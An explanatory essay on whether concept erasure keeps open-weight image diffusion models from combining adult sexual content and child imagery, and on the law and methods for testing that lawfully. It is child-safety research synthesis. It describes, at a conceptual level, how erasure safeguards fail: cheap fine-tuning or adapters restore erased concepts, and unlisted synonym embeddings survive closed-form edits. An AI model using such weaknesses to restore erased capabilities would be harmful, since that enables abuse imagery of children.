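# Does concept erasure stop released image models from combining explicit and child imagery?

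## How image models combine separately learned concepts

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, from which the models learn concepts, which are properties that an image either shows or does not show, such as a dog, falling snow, or a person wearing glasses. A model can also combine concepts that never appeared in the same training image. Researchers call this composition, and much of the usefulness of image models depends on it, since no training set contains every combination a user might request.

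A model that has learned from adult sexual content and from ordinary pictures of children may combine the two and produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) without having seen any abuse images. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), guidelines that the child-safety organisation Thorn drew up with the group All Tech Is Human and several technology companies, warns of this risk. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that removing CSAM from the training data is necessary, because a well-trained model can generate whatever it saw in training, but probably not enough. Developers have not always removed this material. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) recount in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* how a researcher found links to CSAM in a widely used dataset of five billion captioned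 images after developers had already trained models on it.

Concept filtering and concept erasure are both meant to prevent the combination itself. Filtering removes images of a concept from the data before training, while erasure changes a trained model so that it stops generating the concept. Erasure takes much less compute because the model doesn't have to be retrained from scratch. It is not yet known whether erasure reliably prevents a model from combining sexual content and children once anyone can download the model and change it.

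### The legal definition and the scale of the problem

Under United States law, CSAM is any image or video of "sexually explicit conduct" that involves someone under 18. Creţu and colleagues split this definition into two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct, and conclude that a developer who wants to prevent the combination by filtering must remove at least one of them. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with a generative model. Thorn includes both wholly synthetic pictures and existing photographs with generated elements added. Countries differ in how they treat purely fictional depictions such as drawings.

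Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that monitors abuse imagery worldwide, assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as meeting the legal definition of CSAM in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the just over 4,500 it counted in all of 2025. The new figure covers only still images, so it cannot be compared with the 8,029 images and videos that IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives for 2025. The counts also depend on where analysts looked, and nobody knows how much they missed.

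Some of this material shows real children. Offenders alter photographs of children who had not been abused before, and they make new images of known survivors. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that realistic synthetic images make it harder for investigators to tell which pictures show a child who is currently in danger.

### From a prompt to a picture

The dominant image generators are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. In the common design, three networks share the work:

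- The text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
- The denoiser receives the embedding together with a block of random numbers. At every step it predicts which part of the block is noise, and the program subtracts some of that part.
- The autoencoder turns the finished block into pixels. The block is not itself a picture but a latent, a compressed version of one, which keeps the computation affordable.

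During training, the program adds a known amount of noise to the latent of a real image, and the denoiser learns to predict that noise from the noisy latent and the caption. Developers usually train only the denoiser from scratch and reuse an existing text encoder and autoencoder unchanged, as Creţu and colleagues did in their experiments. The denoiser is therefore the part that learns to connect text with images, and most concept erasure methods edit it. Editing only the denoiser leaves intact all the text encoder's information about what words mean.

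A prompt steers the process through a rule that Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans proposed in 2022 under the name classifier-free guidance. For part of the training the developer leaves the captions out, so that the denoiser also learns to predict noise with no prompt at all. When a user later asks for a picture, the program obtains two predictions at each step, one with the prompt (conditional) and one without it (unconditional), and combines them:

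prediction = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional)

The number s is the guidance scale. Take a single number in the latent and the prompt "a dog wearing a hat". Suppose the denoiser predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, so the prompt contributes 0.10. With s = 0 the program ignores the prompt and uses 0.20, and with s = 1 it uses 0.30. With s = 5 it uses 0.20 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.70, well beyond either prediction. The program repeats this calculation for every number in the latent at every step. Users usually set s above 1 because exaggerating the prompt's contribution gives pictures that match the prompt more closely.

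The procedure is the same whether or not the prompt resembles a training caption. The text encoder produces an embedding for any sentence, and the denoiser produces a prediction for any embedding. Whether the finished picture shows both the dog and the hat depends on what the denoiser learned about each and whether it learned them as separate concepts.

### When composition succeeds and when it fails

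The standard example of a successful combination is a chair in the shape of an avocado. Early text-to-image models drew one on request, although their developers had no reason to think the training data contained any. Failures are just as easy to find. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) prompted a publicly available model for animals in unusual colours. It produced the lizards and goldfish correctly, but when prompted for an oddly coloured panda, it tended to tint the background or the lighting instead. They suggest the likely reason is that the training data shows lizards in many colours and pandas in only one, so the model had no examples from which to learn that a panda's colour can change.

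Guesses of this sort are hard to check on a model trained on billions of images, because nobody knows exactly which combinations the data contain. Okawa and colleagues therefore made a simple synthetic dataset whose combinations they knew. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, which was red or blue and large or small, giving eight combinations. They trained small diffusion models on only some of these, such as large red circles, large red triangles and large blue circles, and then tested them on the missing ones. They specified the three properties with short codes instead of written prompts, which ruled out failures caused by a text encoder misinterpreting the prompt.

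The concept distance between two combinations is the number of properties in which they differ. It measured how far a request was from the training data. A small blue triangle, for example, was at distance 2 because the closest training images differed from it in two properties.

The models learned to compose concepts in unseen combinations, starting with those at the shortest distance. By the fourth pass through the training data, a model got the shapes and sizes roughly right but still coloured nearly everything red, the majority colour. At around the twentieth pass, it could produce blue in unseen combinations at distance 1. At around the fortieth pass, it suddenly began producing the small blue triangle, although no training image had shown one.

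The combination appears suddenly because it needs every property to be right. A picture counts as a success only if its shape, colour and size are all correct, so the researchers scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities for the three properties. If a model gets shape and size right 90% of the time but colour only half the time, the average is 77%, while the product is about 41%. In the experiment, colour was the last property the model learned to control. The combination failed until then and appeared at once afterwards.

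Okawa and colleagues put the same point into a formula. Let a model have a probability p of acquiring any single ability in one time step, and suppose that it never loses an ability again. The probability that it has a given ability after t steps is 1 − (1 − p)^t. If a picture needs n abilities at once, and the model acquires them independently, the probability that it has all of them is

P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

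With p = 0.1, a model needs 22 steps to have a 90% chance of learning a single ability. It needs 29 steps for a combination of two, 32 for three and 35 for four. Before rounding, each added ability causes less delay than the one before. If the formula describes real models even roughly, most of the training goes into learning the separate concepts, and combining them takes few extra steps. This is a concern for child safety because a model trained long enough to be good at both concepts has probably had most of the training it needs to combine them.

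The formula's assumptions do not always hold, and the same paper contains cases where composition fails, partly because some combinations are rare in the training data. The researchers varied the number of training images showing a particular combination and found that a model needed a minimum number before it learned to control the relevant property at all. That minimum was about ten images for colour and higher for shape. Models also needed more examples to produce combinations absent from the training data than to produce those included in it. Okawa and colleagues suggested that a filter might therefore not have to catch every image of a harmful concept, as long as the number remaining fell below the threshold.

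The model also entangled concepts that appeared together in training. In one experiment, the researchers chose training images that paired small size with triangular shape. When asked for a small circle, the model drew a small triangle. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix this, and in some cases the new combinations overwrote what the model had already learned.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to commercial models. Okawa and colleagues say their experiments with shapes, like neuroscience experiments on mice and fruit flies, can suggest hypotheses but cannot support direct conclusions about large models. They also repeated the experiment on photographs of celebrities' faces, using gender, smiling and hair colour as the three properties. The model again learned combinations in order of distance, with one exception that they attribute to the predominance of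 women in the dataset. It was slower to produce the under-represented gender in the more distant combinations.

Later work at a more realistic scale gives less reason to rely on the failures. Creţu and colleagues trained text-to-image models on real captioned photographs after filtering out most pictures of children, then tested them on a harmless composition, a child wearing glasses. The remaining images were enough for the models to produce it with only modest extra effort from the user. The panda case offers little reassurance either, because a panda's colour hardly ever varies in photographs, whereas people appear in training data at many ages and in many settings. The models in these experiments learned to separate properties when the training data had that kind of variety. This is an inference from toy worlds and harmless substitutes, but it is consistent with the warnings from child-safety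 organisations, and a developer would need positive evidence before assuming that a particular model cannot make the combination.

### Closed and open weights

What a developer can do about an unwanted ability depends on how people access the model. With closed weights, the company keeps the model's weights (its learned numbers, or parameters) on its own servers, and users send prompts and receive pictures. The company can refuse a prompt, screen a picture before delivering it, suspend an account, or replace the model for everyone at once.

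When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the parameters, and anyone can run the model on their own computer. The filters that screen prompts and pictures are separate software, so users who run the model themselves can remove them, and they can also change the weights. If the developer later discovers a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall existing copies, which work without any connection to the developer. Ó Ciardha and colleagues conclude that after a download no central authority can restrict what a user does with the model.

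Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, usually to improve it at a particular subject or style. An adapter is a small file of weight changes that a user adds to a model to specialise it without retraining the whole model. The best-known kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

Both techniques have many innocent uses, and they are a large part of why artists and researchers want open weights. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service, but Creţu and colleagues note that the customer must then choose among the methods the provider offers, and the provider can inspect the data. A person with the weights on their own machine faces no such limits.

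The only safeguards present in every copy of an open model are those in its weights, and users can train those weights further. Concept erasure appeals to developers because it changes the weights, so users cannot simply remove it as they can a filter. It still has to withstand deliberate attempts to undo it.

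## What "robustly unable" means and how it can be tested lawfully

A model may fail to produce a picture under ordinary prompts and still produce it for someone who tries more often, words the request differently or retrains the model first. Whether a model is unable to do something therefore depends on who is trying and what they can do to it. Creţu and colleagues make this precise with a security game, a device from cryptography in which a player tries to obtain a forbidden result. The player's probability of winning measures how insecure the system is. One round of the game has four steps:

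1. The player adapts the model, for example by fine-tuning it, or leaves it unchanged.
2. The player picks a prompt and a block of starting noise.
3. The model generates one image.
4. A judge labels the image, and the player wins if it has the property the player wanted.

Suppose a developer does not want a model to draw dogs wearing hats. A customer of a closed model can usually choose only the prompt, and cannot adapt the model unless the company sells fine-tuning. Someone who has downloaded the weights can choose the adaptation, the prompt and the noise. The same game covers both kinds of release, so they can be compared.

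The fourth step is difficult. Creţu and colleagues used human raters for most of their labelling, and the raters did not always agree on whether a picture showed a child wearing glasses. Whether a picture shows sexual conduct is more ambiguous. The researchers conclude that a defence should aim to make a model useless to offenders, because nobody may be able to decide whether the defence has prevented every image that could count as CSAM. The law sets a stricter standard, since a crude picture that no offender would want can still be illegal.

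### Measuring difficulty instead of proving inability

Ideally, no choice of adaptation, prompt and noise would ever win the game. Creţu and colleagues explain that nobody can currently establish this, because the theory of image models is too immature for a formal proof and a tester cannot try every input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 ten-word prompts, before counting the different blocks of noise, and the search would have to start again for each adaptation because each one produces a new model.

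People who misuse models cannot try everything either, so a tester can ask how long success would take. Let r be the probability that a single try succeeds. One try fails with probability 1 − r, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − r)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − r)^n. The number of tries needed to succeed with probability α, written Q, is the smallest n for which

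1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ α

Moving the terms around gives (1 − r)^n ≤ 1 − α. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − r), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − r)

and Q is the right-hand side rounded up. For the dog in a hat, with α = 0.95 and an assumed five seconds to generate and check each picture, the results are:

| Chance of success per try (r) | Tries needed (Q) | Time needed |
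|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11 | 55 seconds |
| 0.01 | 299 | 25 minutes |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 42 hours |

Even if an edit cut the success rate from one in four to one in ten thousand, a computer left running over a weekend would probably still produce the image. Creţu and colleagues make a similar point about offenders, who are highly motivated, may share costs and may not mind waiting days. They think a small Q is enough to show that a defence has failed, but they doubt that a large Q can show that it has succeeded.

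A tester can also use the formula to calculate the limits of what failure shows. If 299 tries in a row produce no dog in a hat, the tester can rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.1% remains quite possible. As a rule of thumb, n failures in a row rule out rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level.

Even this conclusion holds only for the prompting strategy that the tester used. If a strategy picks at random from a thousand prompts, of which one always works and the rest never do, its success rate is 0.001. A tester would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing even one success. Erasure can therefore fail every time for a user who finds the working prompt, even though the average success rate is low.

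### The standard for open weights

Creţu and colleagues combine the cost of adapting a model with the cost of prompting it. If adaptation takes time t₁, and generating and checking one image takes t₂, a defence is adequate against a given player when

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

where t_max is a period the developer considers long enough. Their example is 20 years. With a closed model that nobody outside the company can adapt, t₁ is zero and the defence has to make Q very large. With open weights, they say, the defence should aim to make t₁ itself close to t_max, so that successful adaptation takes about as much effort as training a model from scratch.

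The cost of training from scratch limits how much protection a safeguard in released weights can add, because anyone able to train a capable image model on data of their choosing doesn't need the released one. Current models are far below that limit. Creţu and colleagues report that existing methods of adaptation take less than an hour on hardware that anyone can rent cheaply, whereas training one popular open model took tens of thousands of hours of processor time.

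Even a safeguard that met the standard would have a weakness, because once one person has adapted the model and shared the result, t₁ is zero for everyone who receives it. A developer therefore has to consider the best-equipped person likely to make the attempt, as well as the typical user.

By this standard, concept erasure makes an open model robustly unable to produce a combination if the edited model does not produce it within any realistic number of tries and restoring the ability takes nearly as many resources as training a new model. A single method that works with few resources is enough to show that an edit falls short, so anyone who claims that an edit meets the standard has to argue that no such method exists, including ones not yet invented.

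In *Position*, a paper on child safety as a research problem, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) argue that CSAM calls for exact unlearning, a strict guarantee that the abuse images in a training set have no influence on the model's output. They note that current erasure methods are vulnerable to adversarial prompts and offer only probabilistic assurance. The most direct way to achieve exact unlearning is to retrain the model without those images.

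Exact unlearning is a stronger guarantee than the time-based standard, but it addresses a different danger. A model that was never trained on an abuse image satisfies it automatically, yet may still combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children. Kale and colleagues recognise this and list preventing unwanted combinations, which they call concept fusion, as a separate open problem. For that problem, the standard based on difficulty is the more useful of the two.

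### The law on testing

Researchers cannot directly run the security game on the combination of explicit and child imagery, because the model would produce CSAM if the safeguard failed. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) states that in several jurisdictions, including the United States, attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful whatever the purpose and whether or not the attempt succeeds. On that reading, a developer could break the law by testing even a perfect safeguard.

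Kale and colleagues describe what the law allows each group to do, mainly from an American perspective. Members of the public may not access CSAM, train a model on it or generate it. AI developers and the platforms that host models face the same bans, with narrow exceptions, but they may compare files with lists of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known images. Reporting hotlines may hold the material and train detection tools on it, but they may not generate more. Only law enforcement agencies may test what a model can produce, and they might lack the money or technical expertise to do it.

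In the United States, the constitutional protection of free speech extends to wholly synthetic images unless they are obscene or show an identifiable real child. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery), Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) trace this rule to the Supreme Court's 2002 decision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. Congress responded to the decision with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which prohibits obscene synthetic depictions.

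Obscenity depends partly on community standards and on whether a work has serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mai and colleagues observe that nobody can tell from an image whether it meets this test. The exception for non-obscene images therefore does little to help testers, who cannot know in advance what a model will generate or how a court would judge it. Mai and colleagues found no federal or state exemption that would let approved organisations test whether a system can produce CSAM.

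In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child, a term that covers photorealistic AI images. Under section 1B of the Act, *Exception for criminal proceedings, investigations etc*, defendants are not guilty if they prove that making the image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, and there is also an exception for the intelligence services. These provisions did not give developers a secure basis for routine testing. The Home Office wrote in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested whether their models could make such images, and so could not tell when their safeguards had failed.

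To solve this, the government added a "technology testing defence" to the Crime and Policing Bill. The Home Office memorandum describes the proposal as it stood before Parliament in November 2025. The Secretary of State would authorise particular people or organisations to investigate whether someone had made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether it could be used for that purpose. The second case covers a general-purpose model whose developer never intended that use.

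Ministers could attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, and suspend or withdraw it. They could also make breaching the conditions a criminal offence punishable by a fine. The regulations would need Parliament's approval. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) names the IWF as one possible approved tester, so a British hotline might be allowed to do what Kale and colleagues say hotlines cannot.

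The Bill became the Crime and Policing Act on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* factsheets. Mai and colleagues report that the defence is in section 111 and that officials have not yet put it into operation. Most researchers therefore have no working, lawful way to test for the real combination in either the United States or England and Wales.

*Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for use in creating child sexual abuse images. The official text marks the section as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force. Mai and colleagues explain that the offence depends on the maker's intention, not on what the program can produce. It would not by itself require the developer of a general-purpose model to prove that the model is unable to combine explicit and child imagery.

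Mai and colleagues do not examine European Union law. Creţu and colleagues, who worked at institutions in Germany, Switzerland and the United States, write that generating CSAM is illegal in their jurisdictions.

Legal permission would remove only some of the obstacles. Kale and colleagues point out that exposure to CSAM can cause trauma, including post-traumatic stress disorder, so a lawful test could still harm the people who review the images. Mai and colleagues add that publishing a weakness can help offenders, and that researchers have no coordinating body through which to disclose one safely. A scheme for a few approved testers would also do little for the many academic groups that develop erasure methods, who would still need substitutes because they test repeatedly as they refine a method.

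### Proxy concepts

A proxy concept is a harmless concept that researchers test in place of one they cannot lawfully generate. Creţu and colleagues chose "a child wearing glasses", with glasses standing in for sexually explicit conduct. They counted sunglasses, goggles and monocles as glasses. They chose this proxy because, as in the real problem, a model can learn about the two concepts from separate pictures, and because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether a viewer perceives that person as a child.

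In a smaller experiment, Kale and colleagues used substitutes for both halves of the combination. They trained diffusion models on photographs of people with blonde hair and photographs of people wearing glasses, with no photograph showing both. Given enough training images, the models generated blonde people wearing glasses. This is good evidence that models can combine attributes of a person that appear only separately in the training data, as Okawa and colleagues' experiment with coloured shapes had suggested. It does not show how easily models combine content that changes the whole body or scene.

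Creţu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own proxy, pictures of children wearing glasses. These pictures contain faces, but many do not show bodies, and the bodies they do show are clothed. CSAM is more complex, and a model's ability to produce the proxy may differ from its ability to produce CSAM. A more complex proxy might be closer to the real case, but even an unprotected model might need much more training data to produce it. The researchers cannot check whether their proxy is a good substitute because that would require generating the illegal material.

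Mai and colleagues give two reasons why results on proxies might not transfer. A model may represent the real content differently in its weights, and offenders may customise models in ways that proxy experiments do not reproduce. Mai and colleagues suggest that authorised organisations could use section 111 to repeat proxy experiments on real material. If the results agreed, researchers elsewhere could rely on the proxies with more confidence, without handling the material themselves.

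A developer who has erased sexual content from a model cannot test that edit by asking for glasses, because the edit did not target glasses. A proxy test has to apply the same erasure method to a harmless concept in another copy of the model and then try to bring that concept back. The result is evidence about the method and only indirectly about the model the developer plans to release.

Researchers can sometimes directly test one of the two concepts in the real combination. Mai and colleagues list adult nudity and child-related content among the substitutes now in use. A model that could not produce one of the concepts, even after determined adaptation, could not produce the combination either. This reasoning works only when the developer has tried to remove an entire concept. If the edit is meant to block the combination and leave both concepts intact, generating each concept separately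 does not test the block.

### Assessment without generating images

Some researchers avoid the legal problem by examining the model's internal state instead of its pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues developed Gaussian probing, which looks for signs that someone has trained an adapter on a particular kind of content. The method attaches the adapter to its base model and runs the denoiser on random noise without a prompt. At each step it records activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers, but it never converts the result into an image.

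In the simplest version, the program averages these activations over T denoising steps and m different blocks of noise:

Φ(adapter) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ(adapter, noiseⱼ)

Here Hₜ is the set of activations at step t, and Φ is a fixed-length list of numbers that serves as the adapter's signature. A simple classifier learns to distinguish harmless adapters from harmful ones by their signatures. The method depends on earlier findings that diffusion models organise high-level concepts in their internal activations. If training on a certain type of content shifts those activations in a consistent direction, the classifier can detect the shift.

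A classifier can also score well for the wrong reasons, for instance by recognising which dataset an adapter was trained on. To check this, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a thousand adapters on harmless pictures and a thousand on adult sexual content, drawing on several datasets for each. A method that responds to content should distinguish harmless adapters from sexual ones, but not harmless adapters trained on different datasets. Gaussian probing behaved this way on two of the three base models. On the third, it seemed to use both content and dataset. A comparison method based on the raw weights sometimes scored higher, but it relied more on recognising datasets.

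The researchers then tested adapters that offenders had specialised for CSAM. Authorised organisations kept all the illegal material, and the researchers neither held nor generated any. The samples contained 18, 34 and 74 such adapters for the three base models. Gaussian probing identified every one and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless adapters on two models and about 4% on the third.

Suriyakumar and colleagues describe this as evidence that the groups are separable in their data, and they don't claim near-perfect detection in practice. The formula for repeated tries supports their caution. If the adapters are independent examples, finding 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 15%, and finding 74 out of 74 is compatible with a rate of up to about 4%.

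Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, classify adapters without running the model. They calculate the main direction in which an adapter changes each layer's output, then train a classifier on those directions. Their closest substitute for the real target was the apparent age of the people in an adapter's training pictures. The classifier distinguished adapters trained on adults, youths and children with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They used only harmless adapters, so, as with other proxy tests, the result may not carry over to the real target.

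Neither method can yet show that an erased model is unable to combine two concepts. Both examine what someone trained an adapter on, and Suriyakumar and colleagues explicitly exclude abilities that arise from joining several adapters or merging models. A base model that learned sexual content and children separately has no such adapter to examine.

Extending the approach to base models would probably require examples of models known to be able or unable to make the combination, and someone would first have to establish that lawfully. Suriyakumar and colleagues also chose not to optimise their probes for better detection, because the optimised probes might generate CSAM and the attempt might count as intent to do so. Kale and colleagues suggest searching a model's internal circuits for the ability instead. They found no research that used this approach to audit models for CSAM, and they warn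 that even looking for models to try it on could put researchers at risk.

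## How concept erasure changes a model's weights

Concept erasure takes a trained model and a description of the concept, often just its name, and produces new weights for the same network. Users run the edited model the same way as the original. Erasure methods differ in which weights they change and in what the model learns to produce when a user prompts it for the concept.

Many erasure methods edit the denoiser's cross-attention layers, which use the prompt to guide the picture. Each of these layers multiplies every word's embedding c by two matrices, W_k and W_v, to produce the word's key, W_k c, and its value, W_v c. Every region of the unfinished picture has a query, another list of numbers, which the layer compares with the keys to calculate how much each word matters to that region. The region then receives a mixture of the values in those proportions. With the prompt "a dog wearing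 a hat", the area above the dog's head should match the key for "hat" and receive mostly its value. The denoiser also has self-attention layers, which compare regions of the picture with one another and do not use the prompt.

### Training a model against its own predictions

Much later work builds on ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It needs the concept's name but no collection of pictures, because the original model supplies the training signal:

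1. The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other.
2. Both copies receive the same noisy latent. The frozen copy predicts the noise twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt (conditional) and once with an empty prompt (unconditional).
3. The program combines the frozen copy's two predictions into a target.
4. The trainable copy predicts the noise with the concept's name as its prompt, and the program adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference from the target.

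The target is

target = unconditional − η × (conditional − unconditional)

where η is a positive number that sets the strength of the erasure. This is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. In the earlier example, the denoiser predicted 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, so with η = 1 the target is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. Suppose a user then runs the edited model with a guidance scale of 5. If the edit has left the unconditional prediction at 0.20, the program calculates 0.20 + 5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.30, where the original model gave 0.70. Guidance now pushes the picture away from the concept.

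The formula comes from an aim about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues wanted a picture x to become less probable the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept c:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

For example, two pictures might be equally probable before the edit, where one certainly shows a hat and the other has a 1% chance of showing one. With η = 1, the edit makes the second picture 100 times as probable as the first. The first is now rare, but no finite η makes it impossible.

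The training target follows from this aim by taking logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction. By Bayes' rule, P_old(c | x) is proportional to P_old(x | c) / P_old(x). A noise prediction is, up to scaling, the direction in which the log-probability of a noisy latent falls fastest, so this ratio contributes the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions. Subtracting η times that difference from the unconditional prediction gives the target.

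Gandikota and colleagues tested two versions of ESD that change different weights. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so it acts mainly when a prompt names the concept and interferes little with other concepts. It suits artistic styles, where a developer may want to remove one artist and keep the rest. ESD-u trains the denoiser's other layers, which are active whatever the prompt contains, so its erasure is broader. The researchers used ESD-u for nudity because a model can produce nudity from prompts that never mention it.

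When Gandikota and colleagues erased something large, such as a whole class of objects, removing it more completely did more damage to other concepts. *CRCE* (2025) attributes this kind of damage to the objective, which covers only the target and ignores all other concepts, related or not. Gandikota and colleagues called the erasure permanent, but other researchers have since recovered concepts from models edited with ESD.

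Two other early methods fine-tune the denoiser. Concept ablation trains it to treat the erased concept as a broader one, so a prompt for a particular dog breed might produce a generic dog. Forget-Me-Not, as *EMMA* (2025) describes it, pushes the attention scores for the concept's name towards zero, so the denoiser ignores that word.

### Rewriting the layers that read the prompt

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates the new weights directly, without any training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. The developer supplies a set E of embeddings to erase, a replacement c* for each of them, and a set P of embeddings to preserve. UCE then looks for the matrix W that minimises

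Σ_E ‖W c − W_old c*‖² + Σ_P ‖W p − W_old p‖²

The first sum is small when each erased embedding c produces the output that its replacement used to produce. The second is small when each preserved embedding p produces the same output as before. Least-squares problems of this kind have an exact, or closed-form, solution:

W = (Σ_E W_old c* cᵀ + Σ_P W_old p pᵀ) (Σ_E c cᵀ + Σ_P p pᵀ)⁻¹

Here cᵀ is the embedding written as a row, and multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix. Suppose embeddings contain only two numbers and the old matrix is the identity, which leaves every embedding unchanged. The developer erases (1, 0) by mapping it to (0, 1), and preserves (0, 1).

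- The erased term is the column (0, 1) times the row (1, 0), which is [[0, 0], [1, 0]].
- The preserved term is the column (0, 1) times the row (0, 1), which is [[0, 0], [0, 1]].
- Their sum, the first bracket, is [[0, 0], [1, 1]].
- The second bracket is [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]], which is the identity, so its inverse changes nothing.

The new matrix is therefore [[0, 0], [1, 1]]. It turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as the developer wanted, and leaves (0, 1) unchanged.

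Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and the edit controls only the directions on the developer's lists. Practical versions of the edit add a penalty for any change to W, which keeps unlisted directions close to their old outputs. Suppose the embeddings in the example had a third number, and a synonym of the erased word had the embedding (0, 0, 1), which the original matrix turned into (1, 0). If the developer forgot to list the synonym, it would still produce (1, 0) after the edit.

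UCE changes only W_k and W_v. The text encoder still gives the concept's name the same embedding. The self-attention layers, the rest of the denoiser and the autoencoder keep their weights, and with them whatever they learned about drawing the concept.

The edit takes less than a minute, and a developer can erase many concepts at once. Gandikota and colleagues tested this by erasing artists' names and checking the model with two common measures of quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from a reference set, so lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well pictures match their prompts, so higher is better. Erasing 100 artists raised the FID from 14.5 to 15.1 and lowered the CLIP score from 31.3 to 30.1. Erasing 500 brought the FID to 72.4 and the CLIP score to 21.1, which means the model had become much worse at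 drawing everything else.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed *MACE* to erase many concepts together and to deal with traces that simpler edits miss. The text encoder mixes information between words, so in "a dog wearing a hat" the embedding of "wearing" also carries some information about the dog. Lu and colleagues found that such traces can be enough to produce a concept even without the embedding of its name. MACE removes them in three stages:

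1. A closed-form edit redirects the surrounding words. To erase airplanes, for example, it gives the words around "airplane" the keys and values they would have had if the prompt had said "sky".
2. The developer trains a separate LoRA adapter for each concept on pictures from the original model. An image-segmentation program marks where the concept appears, and training reduces the attention that links this area to the concept's name.
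3. Another least-squares solution merges all the adapters into W_k and W_v. The finished model has no separate adapter that a user could leave out.

The second stage focuses on the later steps of denoising. In the early steps, a portrait is still a vague outline that could become almost anyone, so editing those steps to erase one celebrity can also damage images of others with the same first name. Lu and colleagues report that MACE can erase 100 concepts at once.

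Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that UCE's edit was incomplete, because other embeddings had the same effect on the edited model as the erased one had on the original. Their method, RECE, erases such an embedding with UCE's formula, calculates whether another remains, and repeats. A penalty keeps the embeddings small, because erasing large ones badly damaged unrelated pictures. The procedure takes about three seconds.

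Gong and colleagues generated pictures from 4,703 user prompts, a standard set for testing inappropriate output, and ran a nudity detector on the results. The detector found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. More than half of the detections in each case were feet, bellies or armpits, so the totals overstate how much explicit content the models produced, but the ranking is the same without those categories. *Empty SPACE* (2026) extends the closed-form approach with repeated updates that produce sparse matrices, in which many entries are zero.

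### Lowering the likelihood of the concept itself

ESD and UCE both give the model something to produce in response to the concept's name, either a reversed prediction or the output for another concept. A developer can also try to lower the probability of the concept's pictures directly. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) state this goal in *Beyond Text Prompts*: find weights that minimise

average log P_new(x | prompts that include the concept)

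while keeping the average log-probability for all other prompts about the same as in the original model.

Gradient ascent is the simplest way to pursue the first half of this goal. Ordinary training shows the model an example, calculates the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and adjusts the weight to reduce the error. Gradient ascent uses examples of the unwanted concept and adjusts each weight to increase the error. Diffusion models tend to give high probability to pictures whose noise they predict well, so raising the error makes those pictures less likely.

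If a single weight w has an error of (w − 3)², the slope at w = 2.5 is −1. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training moves w to 2.6, closer to the best value, while gradient ascent moves it to 2.4. The next ordinary step shrinks to 0.08 because the slope flattens as w approaches 3. The next ascent step grows to 0.12, and later steps keep growing. Ascent never reaches a stopping point because the error has no maximum. In an image model, the same weights also serve other concepts, so a developer has to stop early or add a term that limits changes to the rest of the model.

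Task vectors reach a similar result by subtraction. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model to make it better at the concept. The difference between the two sets of weights is the task vector, and the developer subtracts a multiple of it from the original:

θ_new = θ_old − a × (θ_concept − θ_old)

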